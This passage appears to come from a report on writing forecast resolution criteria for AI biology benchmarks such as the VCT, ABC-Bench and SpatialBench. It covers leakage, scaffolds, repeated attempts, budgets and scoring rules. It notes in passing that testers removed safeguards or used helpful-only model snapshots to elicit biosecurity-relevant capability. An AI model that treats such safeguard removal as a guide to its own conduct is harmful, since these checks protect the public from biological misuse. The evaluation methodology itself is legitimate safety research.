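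The risk of leaks still grows with time, as people copy questions to forums and study sites. It also depends on how the test's makers distribute the questions. Laurent and colleagues published the LABBench2 tasks on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, which makes the test easy to use and to find. Meta classes the VCT as a private test, so a model is less likely to come across its answers.

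Testers have several ways to limit the damage, none of them complete:

- They can block sites that host the test. This is cheap, but it relies on a list, and Wang and colleagues point out that checking only dataset sites misses forums, question banks and educational pages. A stricter version is an isolated environment in which the model can search only a fixed collection of documents.
- They can keep search logs that record every query and every page the model opened, so that an auditor can look for leaks afterwards. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Tongyi Deep Research partly because it exposes this record. Some commercial systems may not, and a rule that requires logs could exclude them.
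- They can use private or newly written questions. This gives the best protection against leaks, but outsiders then can't check the questions themselves. A model with live search can also send parts of a private question to a search company.

If a model is compared with experts who had internet access, the criterion should allow search, block the sites that host the test and require logs. The tester can then calculate the score twice, once on all questions and once without those for which the logs show a leaked answer. If both scores meet the threshold, the forecast question resolves as yes. On the VCT's 322 questions, a 4-point increase would be about 13 questions, so this precaution will matter only when a score is close to the threshold. If search is off, the human baseline should ideally come from experts who also worked without it.

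### Specialised biology software

Biologists use dedicated programs to compare DNA sequences, analyse microscope images and, with AlphaFold for example, predict the shapes of proteins. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that testers should evaluate such programs together with advanced models, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. The Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading AI models, cites a June 2026 assessment by the research organisation RAND as evidence that AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. SecureBio built a set of tests called ABLE for a similar purpose and found that models make programs such as AlphaFold easier to use.

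The most detailed published scores come from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on another SecureBio suite. Its three tasks involve designing DNA fragments, dealing with the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Each task permits different tools, so "ABC-Bench with tools" refers to three different conditions. For fragment design, the model gets a command line and Python with a biology library. The other two tasks add web search, plus a sequence-comparison program for the screening task and the manufacturer's simulator for the robot task.

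Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both earned full marks on the robot task in every run, while nine human experts averaged 20%. On fragment design, Gemini averaged 94% and twelve experts averaged 33%. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues report no scores without tools, so it is unknown how much the tools contributed. Meta did compare scores with and without tools on its sequence test, but it switched on Python and the biology libraries together, so the comparison can't separate the value of specialised software from that of ordinary programming.

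The experts' tools also affect the comparison. ABC-Bench required experts to solve the tasks by writing code, and Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held the experts back. An expert would more naturally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and several submissions contained coding errors. A criterion that depends on beating experts should let them use their usual tools, even where these differ from the model's. Otherwise, part of the model's lead will come from being better at programming.

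A list of permitted software may not be enough, because agents operate software in different ways. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, provides a common interface for six agents. Some write commands, while others use an image-analysis program through its graphical interface. An agent that only writes commands can make little use of a program that it can only operate by clicking. The criterion should therefore specify the programs, how the agent can access them, and whether it may install others.

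If a general-purpose model passes a protein-design test by running a specialised AI biology model, one person may say that "an AI" passed and another that the specialised model did most of the design. A forecast about the risk from available systems should count the combination, while one about chatbots alone should exclude specialised biology models by name.

### Agents that plan and retry

An agent combines a model with tools, a memory and a scaffold that lets the model work through many steps and correct itself. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest biology evidence on what the scaffold contributes. Its 146 problems use real spatial biology data, which record where in a tissue different genes are active. The agent passes a problem if it recovers a known result from the data.

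Workman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds. It scored 38.4% in a simple one adapted from software-engineering tests, 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 61.7% in the Latch agent. Workman and colleagues work at LatchBio, which makes the Latch agent, so they had an interest in its doing well. But the 23.3-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

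The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Workman and colleagues compared Opus 4.5 with the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored about 10 points higher in the simple one and 3 points higher in Claude Code, but Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code (45.1%) outscored Opus 4.5 in the simple scaffold. The more elaborate scaffolds helped most on tasks with many steps and intermediate programming. On quality control, Opus 4.5 rose from 21.7% in the simple scaffold to 55.8% in the Latch agent. On analysing spatial patterns, it did better in Claude Code than in the Latch agent (66.7% to 57.4%), but each category has so few problems that this difference could easily be chance.

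Scaffolds help partly by making models use tools they already have. In addition to the simulated robot task, SecureBio ran a test with a real laboratory robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the scripts, and a human assistant passed every error message back to the model until the script ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, a better success rate than in the simulation, even though the simulation gave models a program for checking their scripts. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues suggest that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulation, whereas the laboratory procedure forced it to. Three attempts are too few to establish this, but a criterion should clearly distinguish between a tool that is merely available and one that the scaffold requires the model to use.

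Comparisons on BixBench, a benchmark of computational biology problems, are less clean than SpatialBench's. On its open-answer questions, *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reports 48.8% for its own agent system, 34.4% and 33.4% for two others, and 22.9% for GPT-5. The agent systems may run on different underlying models, so the 26-point spread could reflect differences in the models as well as the scaffolds.

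Some tasks remain hard even with a better scaffold. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) extends this kind of work to whole research problems, in which the agent must get from raw data to a scientific conclusion. The three best combinations of model and scaffold each passed only 8 of 72 runs (11%). The paper lists results by combination instead of by model, and resolution criteria for agent tests should also specify both the model and the scaffold.

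### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

The clearest measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from outside biology. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's standard harness, which treats all providers' models alike, and 99.9% on a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management controls which parts of a long record remain available to the model as it works, for example by condensing earlier steps into a summary.

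OpenAI says its model saturates the test, while the Foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons between models. Both results are correct. If a forecasting question had asked whether GPT-6 Astra would score 80%, the answer would have depended entirely on the harness. The same could happen with any biology benchmark whose makers accept more than one scaffold, even if the question specified the model, the test and the date.

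The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over to biology benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to remember what it has discovered over a long series of moves, so context management should help. A VCT question fits in a single prompt and calls for one answer, which leaves little context to manage. Long analyses of biological data are more like ARC-AGI-3. For those, the 23-point difference on SpatialBench is a better guide than the ARC-AGI-3 result, though it comes from one model on one benchmark.

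### Three rules for scaffolds

A criterion can require one fixed scaffold for all models, accept any publicly available scaffold, or accept any scaffold, public or private. SpatialBench shows how this choice could decide a question about Claude Opus 4.5, if we suppose that outsiders could not obtain the Latch agent.

| Rule | Score that counts | Passes at 45%? | Passes at 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
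| Fixed common scaffold (the simple one) | 38.4% | No | No |
| Any publicly available scaffold (Claude Code) | 48.1% | Yes | No |
| Any scaffold at all (the Latch agent) | 61.7% | Yes | Yes |

A fixed common scaffold makes scores comparable between models and over time, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. SecureBio ran every model in ABC-Bench through Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Meta also used a common scaffold in its cybersecurity tests, a minimal agent with two tools. However, a simple scaffold may underestimate what models could do with richer tools, as Meta acknowledges about its own tests.

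A common scaffold can also suit some models better than others. In SpatialBench's simple scaffold, two versions of Grok together made more than 6,000 formatting errors. They also produced all 119 runs that hit the 100-step limit, and all of those runs failed. Workman and colleagues checked by hand and concluded that the models were at fault, not the scaffold. Still, a format that Grok handles better might have avoided many of the errors. The mismatch could get worse if a question stays open for years, since a scaffold from 2026 may work badly with a model from 2030. The criterion should let the tester update the scaffold enough to run a new model properly, as long as the tester publishes the changes.

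The rule that accepts any publicly available scaffold comes closer to what outsiders can do, so it is the natural choice for a question about access. "Publicly available" needs a definition here too. It could mean only code that anyone can download, or also include paid products such as Claude Code. The question writer should also decide whether the scaffold must have been available when the tester ran it or only by the question's deadline. If only the deadline matters, a company could get a high score with a private agent, put that agent on sale months later, and have the score count.

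Accepting any scaffold comes closest to measuring the most a model can do, which is what an existence question is about. It also makes the result hardest to check, because a developer could report a high score from a private system that nobody else can run, and outsiders could not tell whether the system included hints about the test. The rule is workable only if the criterion requires the developer to publish a description of the scaffold and its tools, and preferably to let an independent tester run it.

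### Whether a tuned scaffold measures the model or its engineers

These rules are most disputed when engineers build a scaffold for one kind of task. A system called Biomni Lab has the leading score, 88.7%, on BixBench-Verified-50, a corrected set of 50 BixBench tasks. *Speak to a Protein* (2025), written by the makers of a rival system, describes Biomni Lab's tools and reference library as "explicitly tuned" for the kind of work that dominates the benchmark. Such tuning would be reasonable for a company that wants its product to be useful.

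Critics of such scores argue that the engineers may have supplied the expertise. SpatialBench provides an example. In some kinds of spatial data, an analyst should keep any cell in which the instrument detects at least 5 to 20 genes. Opus 4.5 typically set the minimum at 10, while the other models typically used 100 or 200, which suit a different type of experiment. This difference reflects what the models know. If an engineer wrote the right minimum into the scaffold's instructions, the other models could pass the same problems without knowing any more biology.

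Defenders of tuned scaffolds reply that no scaffold passes such a test without a capable model inside it, and that human experts also rely on software and reference works made by others. A forecaster worried about misuse may not care whether the model or the scaffold deserves the credit, because the combined system creates the risk if a malicious user can get it. On this view, a test without the tuned scaffold has a large elicitation gap, so a low score is falsely reassuring.

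The two sides are partly answering different questions, but experiments can test some of the disagreement. A tester can run a weaker model in the same scaffold. If it scores almost as well, the scaffold accounts for much of the score. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 narrows in Claude Code, which suggests such an effect, and Meta warns that good tools may hide differences between models. A tester can also try the scaffold on new problems written by someone else. LatchBio built both SpatialBench and the best-scoring scaffold, so a similar advantage on another laboratory's problems would be stronger evidence that the scaffold brings out a general ability in the model.

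For a question about progress in models, the common scaffold is better because improvements in the score then come from the models. For an access question, a tuned scaffold should count if the relevant users can get it. For an existence question, it should count if its engineers finished it before they saw the test questions and included no answers or hints specific to the test. General biological knowledge in the scaffold is harder to rule out, and a ban would probably cause more disputes than it prevented. It would be more practical to require the tester to publish the same model's score in a common scaffold as well, so that readers can see how much the tuning added.

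## Setting the number of attempts, reasoning effort and budget

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. A tester can use this by giving the model several attempts. The tester can also spend more money on each attempt or let the model reason for longer. A criterion needs to limit all three, because extra attempts alone can nearly double a score.

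### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. Testers often run the whole test several times and average the scores to estimate pass@1 more precisely. Pass@k is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one of k attempts. For consensus@k, the tester collects k answers to each question and scores only the most common one.

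Suppose half the questions on a test are easy for a model and half are hard. It solves each easy question with probability 0.8 and each hard one with probability 0.1, so its pass@1 is the average of the two, 45%. With ten independent attempts, it will almost certainly solve every easy question at least once. Its chance of failing a hard question all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it solves about 65% of the hard questions at least once. Its pass@10 is therefore about 83%.

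The consensus@k score also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose each question has one wrong answer that the model gives whenever it is wrong. As the tester collects more votes, the majority answer is more reliably correct on the easy questions and more reliably wrong on the hard ones. With eleven votes (an odd number, to avoid ties), the score is 49.4%, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows.

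| Measure | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Pass@10 | Almost 100% | 65% | 83% |
| Consensus@11, if wrong answers agree | 98.8% | 0.03% | 49.4% |

If the milestone were 60%, this model would miss it with one attempt but reach it with three, since its pass@3 is about 63%. Under these assumptions, voting would not raise its score to 60%, regardless of the number of votes.

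A resolver who knows only a model's average pass@1 can't work out its pass@10, which also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If every question were equally difficult, a model that fails 55% of the time would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.55^10, giving a pass@10 of over 99%. In the example, though, the model has usually solved the easy questions after one or two attempts, and the rest of its attempts go to hard questions that it usually fails. If a model always solved the same 45% of the questions and never solved the others, its pass@1 and pass@10 would both be 45%.

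The standard method uses the results for each question. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, let a model attempt each question n times, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct attempts. They then estimated pass@k for that question as

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and averaged the estimates over all questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, its estimated pass@5 on that question is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. This makes sense, because a random five of the ten attempts have an even chance of including the successful one.

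The shortcut would give 1 − 0.9^5 here, or 41%. Its result tends to be too low when a tester applies it to one question with few attempts, but is too high when a resolver applies it to the average score on a varied test.

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per question to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, because scoring exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. A criterion based on pass@10 should also require more than ten attempts, perhaps 20 or 30. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) shows that one set of stored answers can be used to estimate both pass@k and voting scores for every k smaller than the number of answers. If the tester publishes every answer and its grade, a resolver can calculate whichever measure the criterion uses.

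A second attempt can raise a model's score noticeably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems (13%) in each run. Only four were the same in both, so it solved eight (17%) in at least one run, which is its pass@2 score. The runs weren't exact repeats, because one used the web app and the other used Epoch's own scaffold.

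"Best of ten" is an especially risky phrase in a criterion because it can mean either pass@10 or the best score from ten complete runs. In the worked example, pass@10 is 83%, but the best of ten runs on a test of 322 questions would be only about 48%, because a much higher score would require the model to be lucky on many questions in the same run.

### Rules for voting

Voting gives a different result if the wrong answers disagree. In the worked example, if the model's wrong answers to a hard question are spread evenly over 18 possibilities, at 5% each, the correct answer is the most common one at 10%. With enough votes, the score then approaches 100% instead of 50%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) also makes the general point that the result of voting depends on how incorrect answers split.

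In the VCT format OpenAI uses, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with six statements has 63 possible selections of at least one statement, so a model's wrong answers could differ widely across attempts, but it could also keep making the same mistake.

More votes can also lower a score. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) discusses earlier work on tests with two levels of difficulty, where accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a model solves half the questions with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.4, and its wrong answers agree. It scores 65% with one vote, 66.2% with three and 65.4% with five, then drops towards 50% as more are added. A criterion should therefore fix the number of votes. If it allows "up to 25 votes", the tester can pick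 the number that gives the best result.

The criterion also has to define which answer wins when a model's attempts disagree. If a model gives answer A four times, B three times and C three times, A wins under a plurality rule but has no majority. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish plurality from strict consensus. A question writer could adopt the rule in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), under which the most common answer wins even without a majority, the tester ignores unreadable answers and breaks ties at random, and a question with no readable answers counts as wrong.

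Sometimes the human score is a consensus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with an expert baseline of 80% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI calculated that baseline from the experts' most common answer to each question. A criterion that uses this baseline but gives the model only one attempt would compare a single answer with a group's vote. Consensus@k, with k close to the number of experts, would be a fairer comparison.

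### When retries are useful

Pass@k measures what a user could achieve in k attempts only if the user can recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as having an oracle pick the best attempt. They tested models on programming problems, where automatic tests can identify correct answers. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the automatic tests picked the answer, but only 44.5% when the answer picked was the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the benefit of the extra attempts therefore depended on having a reliable way to check the answers.

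Some computer-based biology tasks have a similar check. For example, a simulator can show whether a script for a laboratory robot runs, so a user can easily discard scripts that fail. Pass@k is reasonable for such tasks. But a user who gets advice on a failed experiment may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the advice was right. Suppose that takes three weeks and each new suggestion has a 10% chance of being right. Someone willing to try ten times would make 6.5 attempts on average, which would take about 20 weeks, and would have a 35% chance of still having no correct suggestion after 30 weeks. Pass@1 is closer than pass@k to what this person experiences. So is consensus@k, because anyone can ask a model the same question ten times and follow the most common advice without knowing which answer is correct.

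The main objection to using pass@1 is that it might lead a forecaster to underestimate the risk from a malicious person, who may keep trying for months and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI already assumes this persistence when it tests its safeguards. In one test in the Astra card, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every one of an attacker's attempts.

Repeated attempts help more when a person can see each failure as it happens. If a project has five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, a single attempt at the whole project succeeds 33% of the time (0.8^5). If the person notices each failed step and can repeat it once, the chance rises to 82% (0.96^5). If a failure shows only at the end, so that the person has to repeat the whole project, two attempts give a 55% chance of at least one success. In discussing a protein test, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026)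 says that biological experiments are costly and errors compound from step to step, so OpenAI expects a real change in capability only when the success rate of each step is fairly high.

Retries seem to add less than pass@k implies, at least for written advice. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues could compare answers from several leading models, but they still did much worse on the VCT than o3 did alone. Having more answers did not make up for their difficulty in choosing between them. A motivated expert might choose better, so this result applies more to amateurs than to trained attackers.

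Retries may also add less on the VCT than in the worked example, because GPT-5.5 seems to give much the same answers each time. SecureBio averaged the pre-release GPT-5.5's score over at least ten runs and gives a margin of ±0.3 percentage points. If that margin is the standard error across ten runs, the scores of single runs typically varied by about one percentage point. The model in the worked example would vary by about two on a test of the same length. SecureBio would have to publish a pass@10 score to show how much retries actually add.

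The objection is stronger for long tasks that a user can supervise. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's explanation that this model did worse in some biology experiments because it checked its own work unproductively and misjudged the scope of tasks. He replies that no smart user would let the model sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000, 24-hour study without stepping in or trying again. He thinks the relevant measure is what such a user could get out of the model, which a single unattended run underestimates.

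A reasonable compromise is to use pass@k where a computer or a quick inspection can check the result, and pass@1 or consensus@k where only laboratory work can. If the forecast concerns a patient expert, the writer can add a second question that uses pass@k with a small k, such as three or five, to reflect how many failures that person could realistically tolerate.

### Reasoning effort

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings such as "low", "high" or "xhigh". More reasoning takes longer and costs more.

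Justen (2025) tested models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering did not substantially improve its scores over simply asking the question, but the extended reasoning settings of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did. The models tested are now well behind the frontier, but the results suggest that a resolution criterion should specify the effort setting more strictly than the wording of the prompt.

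More recent biology results rarely show the same model at several effort levels. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at xhigh and reported no results at a lower setting. In the text of its Astra card, OpenAI gives one raw score for each test of practical laboratory skill, including 55.78% on the VCT questions, but doesn't say which effort level it used. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that longer runs or different prompting could bring out more capability.

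The closest recent comparison is between OpenAI's Pro models and their standard versions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it described the Pro version as the same model with more computation running in parallel. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report includes scores for an earlier pair, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2, on World Class Bio, a set of 96 advanced questions with free-form answers. Excluding refused questions, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% ± 3.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% ± 0.8%. If those margins are standard errors, the 7-point difference is just short of statistical significance.

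OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised biology model, compares it with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times the inference budget. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse on tests of virology and threat-related knowledge. OpenAI says it expected this because it had not specifically trained the model in those areas. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the budget because the two models also had different training.

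Outside biology, the gain from more effort can be small. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions about office documents at six settings. Moving from the lightest setting to the most expensive made responses take 6.8 times as long and raised accuracy by 4 points, to 63.1%. Most of that gain came from switching to the Pro version rather than from longer reasoning in the ordinary one. Effort may make no difference on a test that a model has already mastered. In a cybersecurity test in the Astra card, GPT-6 Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, though OpenAI suspects that the model had seen related material in training.

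Pro models also make it unclear what counts as one attempt, because a product may run several lines of reasoning in parallel and return a single answer. A criterion should count the answers submitted for grading and limit the hidden work by capping cost or time. Otherwise, a developer could turn a pass@1 test into something close to consensus@k by building the vote into the product.

### What a larger budget bought in mathematics

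The clearest recent evidence on budgets comes from a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 important problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

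Epoch then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives the full record of the problems that Astra attempted more than once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
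|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | None |

A forecast question with a milestone of five solved problems would therefore resolve as yes if it counted all of Epoch's attempts, but as no under the official protocol. The limit per attempt explains much of this difference, because every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Even unlimited attempts under that limit would not have raised the official score if the only successes had been the ones in this table. Luck also mattered, since Astra's official attempt at problem 548 used more than $500 without finding a proof, while another attempt succeeded for $363.

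The same record shows that the shortcut for pass@k can be badly wrong. Astra made about three attempts at each of 61 problems and succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If all the problems had been equally hard, it should have solved about 20% of them, or 12 to 13, at least once. It solved five, because nearly all its successes came from a few problems it solved repeatedly.

The official score also depended on how Epoch calculated costs. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that Epoch meant to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and disqualified a solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. Under the original prices it would have counted, and the score would have been three of 68. They acknowledge that the correction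 is imperfect, because the model could see its remaining budget and paced its work by the wrong figure.

If a criterion has no budget limit, the count can rise much further. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October 2026, including some solved by people and AI systems outside Epoch. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that developers often don't disclose how many attempts or how much computing power their mathematical results took. Such results may reasonably count toward a question about whether a capability exists, but they can't count toward one about affordable capability unless the developer publishes the cost.

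No biology benchmark seems to offer a comparable record, which would show the same model's results under a fixed budget and a much larger one, along with the cost of each success. The comparisons between Pro and ordinary models are the nearest substitute, but they cover written answers and give no cost per solved question. The Erdős figures shouldn't serve as an estimate for biology, because a computer can check a proof for almost nothing, which let Epoch use every success, however rare. Scores on a biology benchmark with automatic checks, such as a computer-based design task, might rise with a larger budget in a similar way. VCT scores probably wouldn't, because each question calls for one short answer.

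### The budget clause

A budget clause has to state the number of attempts, how the tester turns them into a score, the effort setting, and a limit on money or time.

Describing the effort setting is better than naming it, because developers use different labels and change them. The next model may not have an "xhigh" setting, for example. If the question is whether a capability exists, the clause can require the highest setting the developer has. If the question is whether certain users have access to the capability, the clause should require the highest setting open to those users, and the writer should say whether a more expensive Pro version counts.

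A limit in money is easy to understand and reflects what users can afford. But prices change, so over several years a model could pass because computing became cheaper, even if the model did not improve. That is useful if the question is about access but misleading if it is about the progress of models. Internal models may have no public price, so the writer can limit the number of tokens instead. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) does this for another set of unsolved problems, allowing one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. Price changes don't affect a token limit, although models differ in how much they accomplish per token. How much a model can do within a time limit depends partly on the speed of the developer's computers, so a time limit works best as a second limit alongside money or tokens.

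For an access question based on the VCT, the clause could read:

> The tester gives the model ten attempts at each test question, at the highest reasoning effort available to the users named in this forecast question. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The score is the average share of correct answers across the ten attempts. Each attempt ends after one hour or once it has cost $5 at the developer's public prices on the day of the test, whichever comes first. If the model has not submitted an answer by then, the attempt counts as wrong. The tester publishes the answer and grade for every attempt.

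The limits of one hour and $5 per attempt are examples; the $5 limit would cap the whole test at $16,100 (322 questions × 10 attempts × $5). To use consensus instead, the writer would replace the sentence about the average with "The score is the share of questions on which the most common of the ten answers is correct, with ties broken at random." For a task that a computer can check, the writer could specify pass@5, calculated with the standard estimator from at least 20 attempts, and apply the spending limit to each attempt.

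## Fixing the test version, answer format and scoring rule

The budget clause above counts correct answers to "each test question", which is precise only if everyone agrees on which questions are in the test and what makes an answer correct. For the VCT, a tester can use all 322 questions or only the 101 without images, and can ask for multiple-choice or open-ended answers. That makes four possible tests, and testers also have to decide whether a partly correct answer earns credit.

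### Rival top scores on the VCT

xAI and Anthropic published VCT results about a week apart in November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 61% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. Anthropic reported 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both compared their model with the same human average of about 22%, so a reader could easily conclude that Grok was 13 points ahead.

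The models took different versions of the test. xAI used only questions without images. Anthropic describes its questions as combining text with images but doesn't say how many there were, so it may have used all 322 or just the 221 with an image. It used the "multiple select" format, which it calls the most challenging variant of the test, with the same all-or-nothing scoring as OpenAI. xAI describes its version only as multiple-choice.

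If Anthropic used all 322 questions, Opus 4.5 answered about 154 correctly. Grok 4.1 answered about 62 of the text-only questions correctly, so it would need about 92 of the 221 image questions, or 42%, to match Opus 4.5. On FigQA, a LAB-Bench test of reading figures from biology papers, Grok 4.1 scored 34% and Opus 4.5 scored 69%, although Anthropic let its model crop the figures. FigQA is too different from the VCT to convert scores directly, but Opus 4.5 could easily have been ahead on the full VCT.

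The companies also elicited their models' capabilities differently. xAI removed Grok's safeguards. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5, some of them helpful-only, and reported the highest score. It also provided search and research tools for its knowledge-based evaluations, which probably include the VCT.

TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT scores, describes the test as 322 multimodal questions and ranks Opus 4.5 first at 48%. It lists no Grok model. Omitting a text-only score makes sense on a page about the full test, but the page doesn't give that as the reason. If a forecast question had asked whether any model would reach 60% "on the VCT" by the end of 2025, one side could have cited xAI for yes and the other TakeoverBench for no.

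The same model can have two scores on the same test. xAI reported a VCT score of 60% for Grok 4 in the Grok 4.1 card but 55% in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Grok 4's other biology scores are identical wherever both cards report them, so xAI seems to have changed or rerun only the VCT. The later card doesn't specify whether the questions included images. Later Grok models scored higher, according to the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the second of which was published under xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI.

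| Model | Reported VCT score | Questions | Answer format | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61% | Text only | Multiple choice | xAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | With images, number not stated | Multiple select | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | Not stated | Multiple choice | xAI |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | All 322 | Not stated | SecureBio |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | Probably with images | Not stated | xAI |
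| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Probably with images | Not stated | SpaceXAI |

SpaceXAI also runs an internal test called "Biosecurity VCT", on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. The test includes both questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer. A criterion should therefore give the test's full name and the number of questions.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Suppose each question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 87% of the time, independently of the others. If the tester gives credit for each correct judgement, the model scores 87%. If the model must get all six right, it scores 43% (0.87^6). A milestone of 50% would resolve yes under the first rule and no under the second.

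SecureBio also reports how many human experts each model outperforms on matched questions. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert, and the pre-release GPT-5.5 was the second. But GPT-5.5 had a higher overall score than any other leading model SecureBio had tested. Gemini would have satisfied a forecast question that required a model to beat every expert, but not one that required 52% on the whole test.

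The full set is the better choice for a question about practical laboratory help, because virologists often have to interpret what they see. The text-only subset lets a question include models that can't read images. But the human average of 22% covers questions with and without images, so a text-only criterion needs the experts' average on text-only questions. xAI compared its text-only score with the overall average, as Meta did.

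### ProtocolQA before and after the answer options

ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench that has questions about why an experiment following a common laboratory protocol failed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. The template leaves a blank for the ProtocolQA score at which a developer would begin more thorough testing. As reference points, it gives 79% for human experts and consensus@32 scores of 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

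The much newer GPT-5.3 Codex has a reported ProtocolQA score of only 43.8%, against an expert baseline of 54%. The score for OpenAI's models had fallen by 29 points and the expert baseline by 25. The drop in the expert baseline suggests that the test had changed.

METR specifies the multiple-choice version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists "ProtocolQA Open-Ended", in which the model has to write its own answer, and the later pair of figures almost certainly comes from that version. The earlier model score is also a consensus of 32 answers, but there is no indication that the later one is.

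Without answer options, a test-taker has to find the fault instead of recognising it in a list. The new format also makes lucky guesses much rarer. If each question had four options and the experts knew 54% of the answers, guessing the rest at random would bring their score to 65.5%. To reach 79%, they would have to guess correctly on just over half the questions they didn't know. People with laboratory experience could plausibly do that by narrowing each choice to about two options. Some of the difference could also come from using different experts or stricter grading, so the 25 points can't be attributed to the answer options alone.

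A question that asks whether AI will "match experts on ProtocolQA" could resolve either way, depending on the test version. On the multiple-choice version, Grok 4.1 tied with the experts at 79% and Opus 4.5 beat them with 90.7%. GPT-5.3 Codex, though newer than both, scored 10 points below the experts on the open-ended version.

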